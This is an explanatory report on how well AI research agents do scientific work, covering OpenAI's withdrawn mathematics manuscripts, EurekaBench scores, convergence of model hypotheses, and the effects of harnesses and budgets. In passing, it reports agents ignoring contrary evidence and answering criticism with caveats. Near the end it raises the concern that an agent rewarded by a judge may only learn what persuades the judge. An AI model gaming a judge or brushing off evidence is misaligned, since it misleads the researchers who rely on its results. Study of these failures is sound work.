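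A day later, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two used. The company also revised 14 more, as Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports. Three withdrawals out of 722 is 0.4%, but the overall error rate is unknown because mathematicians have examined only part of the collection. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported in late November that about 42% of the main results had Lean proofs. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the collection to be correct or repairable, but he also expects errors, possibly serious ones, among the proofs without Lean versions.

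A manuscript has to be more than correct to count as new knowledge. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in number theory, his speciality, and found seven of them relevant. Only one had a formal verification, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). One mathematician's sample can't represent all 722 manuscripts, but it shows why they can't each be counted as an insight.

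Several mathematicians also suspect that the model, rather than anybody at OpenAI, came up with some of the questions, which were very specialised or ran against expert belief. OpenAI did not answer when *Scientific American* asked about this. If the mathematicians are right, the model did more of the research than the company claimed, but it could also have picked questions it was likely to answer. Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems that the model failed to solve, which would help outsiders judge how selective the collection is.

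### Whether a program can score the work

In these successes, a program could check many or all of the results. This suggests a simple explanation for the gap elsewhere: agents do well when a program can check the result, and poorly when somebody has to decide what would settle the question. With automatic scoring, each attempt takes little effort, so an agent can make 150 attempts and test many bad ideas, while a scientist who can run only three experiments a year has to choose them well.

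If this explanation is right, agents should do worse at the same task when they can't see how it is scored. Jaffe and Sherburn found that they did, though on only four tasks. The explanation also fits the results from EurekaBench, where agents nearly matched the human work on predictions but fell far behind on insights. It fits the shadow evaluations too, where agents did good engineering on badly chosen experiments.

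But a checkable answer is not enough for agents to do well. Lean can verify a proof with near certainty, and Astra still failed on 66 of the 68 Erdős problems in the benchmark run. A program also graded the spatial biology tasks from LatchBio, and the best agents passed only about 11% of attempts. In the alignment projects, a slightly better method earned a slightly higher score, so the agents could improve step by step. Lean can detect an error in a proof, but it doesn't measure whether an agent's strategy is getting closer to resolving an unsolved conjecture. A more accurate explanation is that agents do well when they can see a score that rises with partial progress.

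Even this version of the explanation doesn't cover every case. GPT-5.2's reviews of scientific papers compared well with the best human ones, although no program scored them as the agent wrote. Co-Scientist had no score for the superbug hypothesis it ranked first. But people had already framed both tasks. GPT-5.2 had a finished paper to criticise, and Co-Scientist had a precise question from a specialist. Agents may therefore struggle less with the lack of a score than with deciding what to investigate and what evidence would count as an answer.

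### Habits that come from training

Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, argue that this difficulty comes from how developers build and train language models. Their argument does not extend to mathematics, where a proof assistant can return errors within seconds. In materials science, a quantum-mechanical calculation takes hours and gives only a proxy for a material's stability. Making the material can take months, and somebody then has to interpret the result.

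Their argument has four parts:

- **Choice of problem.** AI projects favour questions with plentiful data and a number to optimise. A system can search for a battery material that conducts ions well, but people have to decide whether conductivity is what holds batteries back.
- **Missing knowledge.** Published papers teach a model little about failed experiments or the practical know-how of a laboratory.
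- **Pressure towards consensus.** After the first stage of training, developers adjust a model towards answers that human raters prefer. Raters tend to prefer familiar answers, which makes the model's output less varied.
- **Weak feedback.** Most benchmarks reward a single correct prediction, while an investigation requires a scientist to change course when a result doesn't fit.

Bisht and colleagues tested the third part with 12 models from four companies. Each model read 50 papers on materials science and 52 on biology, and proposed ten new hypotheses to extend each paper. The researchers compared the proposals by cosine similarity and by Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct items a set contains. For ten hypotheses, the score ranges from 1 if they are identical to 10 if they are unrelated.

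| | Materials science | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of proposals from the same model | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| Similarity of proposals from different companies' models | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| Distinct hypotheses in ten from one model | 2.9 | 2.6 |
| Distinct hypotheses in ten from ten models | 3.6 | 3.1 |

A scientist who consults ten models instead of one therefore gains less than one extra hypothesis. The experiment has no human baseline, and ten materials scientists who had just read the same paper might also propose similar next steps. It also doesn't compare models before and after training on human preferences, so it can't show that this training caused the similarity.

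Other studies found the same kind of convergence. In Chen and colleagues' project, 98% of the agents' methods against sycophancy followed one published technique, and 95% of those against power-seeking belonged to one family of methods. All 26 models in the study by Bao and colleagues proposed fewer null hypotheses than human authors did. In the project where six agents pursued four research ideas, the model kept returning to outdated software from its training data, even when the instructions named a newer alternative.

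Bisht and colleagues also cite an analysis by Ríos-García and colleagues of more than 25,000 agent runs. The agents ignored evidence in 68% of runs and revised a belief after contrary evidence in only 26%. The choice of model explained 41.4% of the variation in success and the harness explained 1.5%, as one would expect if the problem lay in the model.

The evidence is much weaker for the claim that models lack range altogether. Chen and colleagues ran two more agents that could proceed only with methods a model judge rated as novel. The novelty score of the winning method rose from 39 to 64 for sycophancy and from 42 to 66 for power-seeking. The human ideas scored 36 and 41, so the agents' ordinary methods already scored about as novel as the human ones. A model's novelty scores are poor evidence, as the comparisons with scientists' ratings showed, but the agents clearly could leave their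 usual approach when forced to. In a separate behavioural audit, the more novel method did much better against power-seeking but worse against sycophancy.

Wen and colleagues also question how much judgment an agent needs. Their agents succeeded in several directions that the researchers had expected to fail. They suggest that if good taste only means picking directions that work, trying many different directions may do as well. This is plausible when an experiment takes two hours, but it would not help a chemist who needs months to make each material.

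### Budgets, harnesses and newer models

The limits could instead come from the test conditions. An agent might do better with more time, clearer instructions or a better harness, and if those changes aren't enough, the next model might still succeed.

More money helped with the Erdős problems, where every failed attempt in the benchmark run ended because the budget ran out. But in the shadow evaluations, both agents left more than half of their model credit unspent. EurekaBench allowed 1,000 iterations, and Geng and colleagues recorded averages of 55 to 206 calls. If a call is roughly an iteration, the iteration limit didn't stop the agents, though the four-hour limit may have.

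Instructions have a clearer effect. Claude Fable 5.1 reached more insights on two EurekaBench problems after a general hint about what makes a good mechanism. In Wen and colleagues' project, nine agents given different, loosely described research directions improved faster and finished higher than nine given none, which soon settled on a few approaches. But in Chen and colleagues' work, 30 runs that started from the human researchers' ideas did no better than 30 in which the agents chose their own. By then the agents used a newer model and shared a survey of the literature, either of which could have made the human ideas less useful.

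The evidence on harnesses is mixed. Wen and colleagues found in early trials that agents did worse with a fixed sequence of steps than with no prescribed workflow, because the sequence pushed them into full experiments before they had tested the assumption behind an idea. In the DO Challenge, GPT-5.6 Sol went from no result to about 70% after a change of harness. But in the shadow evaluations, nearly every failure recurred with a different model and harness. A harness can evidently stop a capable model from finishing a task, but nobody has shown that a better harness makes up for an agent's poor judgment.

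For newer models, the most useful evidence comes from several generations on the same benchmark. Geng and colleagues tested three Claude models and two GPT models on EurekaBench:

| | Predictive accuracy | Insight score | Problems with a failed constraint | Listed cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 42.7% | 26.9% | 16 of 26 | $9.75 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 42.9% | 36.2% | 15 of 26 | $17.56 |
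| Claude Fable 5.1 | 47.4% | 42.4% | 15 of 26 | $23.96 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41.9% | 25.9% | 17 of 26 | $2.23 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 47.4% | 29.4% | 10 of 26 | $24.62 |
| Human work | 48.8% | 69.7% | 0 of 26 | not given |

Among the Claude models, insight scores rose by 15.5 points, narrowing the gap to the human score from 42.8 points to 27.3. Predictive accuracy rose by only 4.7 points, which suggests that newer models are getting better at more than optimisation. The GPT models improved more in prediction (5.5 points) than in insight (3.5), although Astra broke constraints on far fewer problems.

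Costs also rose. A run with Astra cost 11 times as much as one with GPT-5.6 Sol, so the table can't show whether better results came from the model or from the extra spending. Five models are also too few for a forecast.

Some gaps were still wide in late 2026, such as the difference in new concepts between agents' and human papers on continual learning.

### Measures modelled on human work

Agents may make discoveries that the measures miss because the experts who write the questions and grade the answers favour work like their own. If this is the main reason for the gap, agents should do better where human preferences don't affect the score, and their low marks elsewhere should be for work that is unfamiliar but sound.

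The alignment projects fit the first prediction. Benchmark scores determined which method was better, regardless of who proposed it, and the agents did better. But the agents could also see their scores and had hundreds of attempts, so these projects can't show which advantage mattered.

The second prediction fits the evidence less well. In EurekaBench, every agent repeatedly broke basic scientific constraints, while the human work broke none. The model judges may have made mistakes, and experts who knew the human solutions helped to write the constraints, but a mechanism that contradicts what everyone in a field accepts is much more likely to be wrong than misunderstood. The worlds with invented physics provide similar evidence. The best model passed only half of them, although no human theory of those worlds existed that could have biased a rubric.

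Some measures favour the agents instead. Chen and colleagues compared the best of about 150 agent methods with a few human ones, and the Erdős set excludes every problem that people had already solved. Correcting all such biases would narrow some gaps and widen others.

The OpenAI manuscripts raise the harder question of whether a correct proof counts as an insight if it explains little. A mathematician writing in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes a senior colleague who tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. If the proof is right, it belongs in a count of solved problems, but arguably not in a count of insights until somebody has worked out why the theorem is true. This standard favours work that people can follow, but in a study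 of human understanding that is its purpose rather than a bias.

The distinction may matter more as agents improve. Wen and colleagues could still understand their agents' methods, and checking them took far less time than inventing them would have. They expect this to change if developers reward agents only for results, and suggest also training agents to make their work easy to understand.

### Which limits the evidence supports

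The strongest evidence of a limit comes from EurekaBench, where seven agents, given four hours per problem, produced mechanisms that explained much less than the published human work and often broke basic constraints. A biased list of questions could explain part of the difference in insight scores, but not the broken constraints. There is also good evidence that agents settle on a few familiar approaches unless somebody assigns them different ones or rejects the usual ones. The evidence that agents respond to criticism by adding caveats instead of running better experiments is weaker, because it comes mainly from detailed records of two research questions.

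None of these studies can show that a limit is permanent, because they all test finished models. To find out whether training causes the lack of range, researchers would have to change one part of the training and keep the rest the same, for instance by comparing one model's hypotheses before and after its adjustment to human preferences. Bisht and colleagues don't claim that AI scientists are impossible, but they expect that different training data and methods will be necessary. They cite a 2016 study in which a model trained on unpublished failed experiments chose better conditions for making new compounds than experienced chemists did. Research agents already record their own failures, so developers could soon have much more of this data.

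Geng and colleagues also propose rewarding agents during training for testing their mechanisms and supporting their insights with experiments. An agent trained this way might become a better scientist, or it might only learn what persuades the judge. Testing it on new problems, with questions from experts who had no part in the training, would help distinguish the two.
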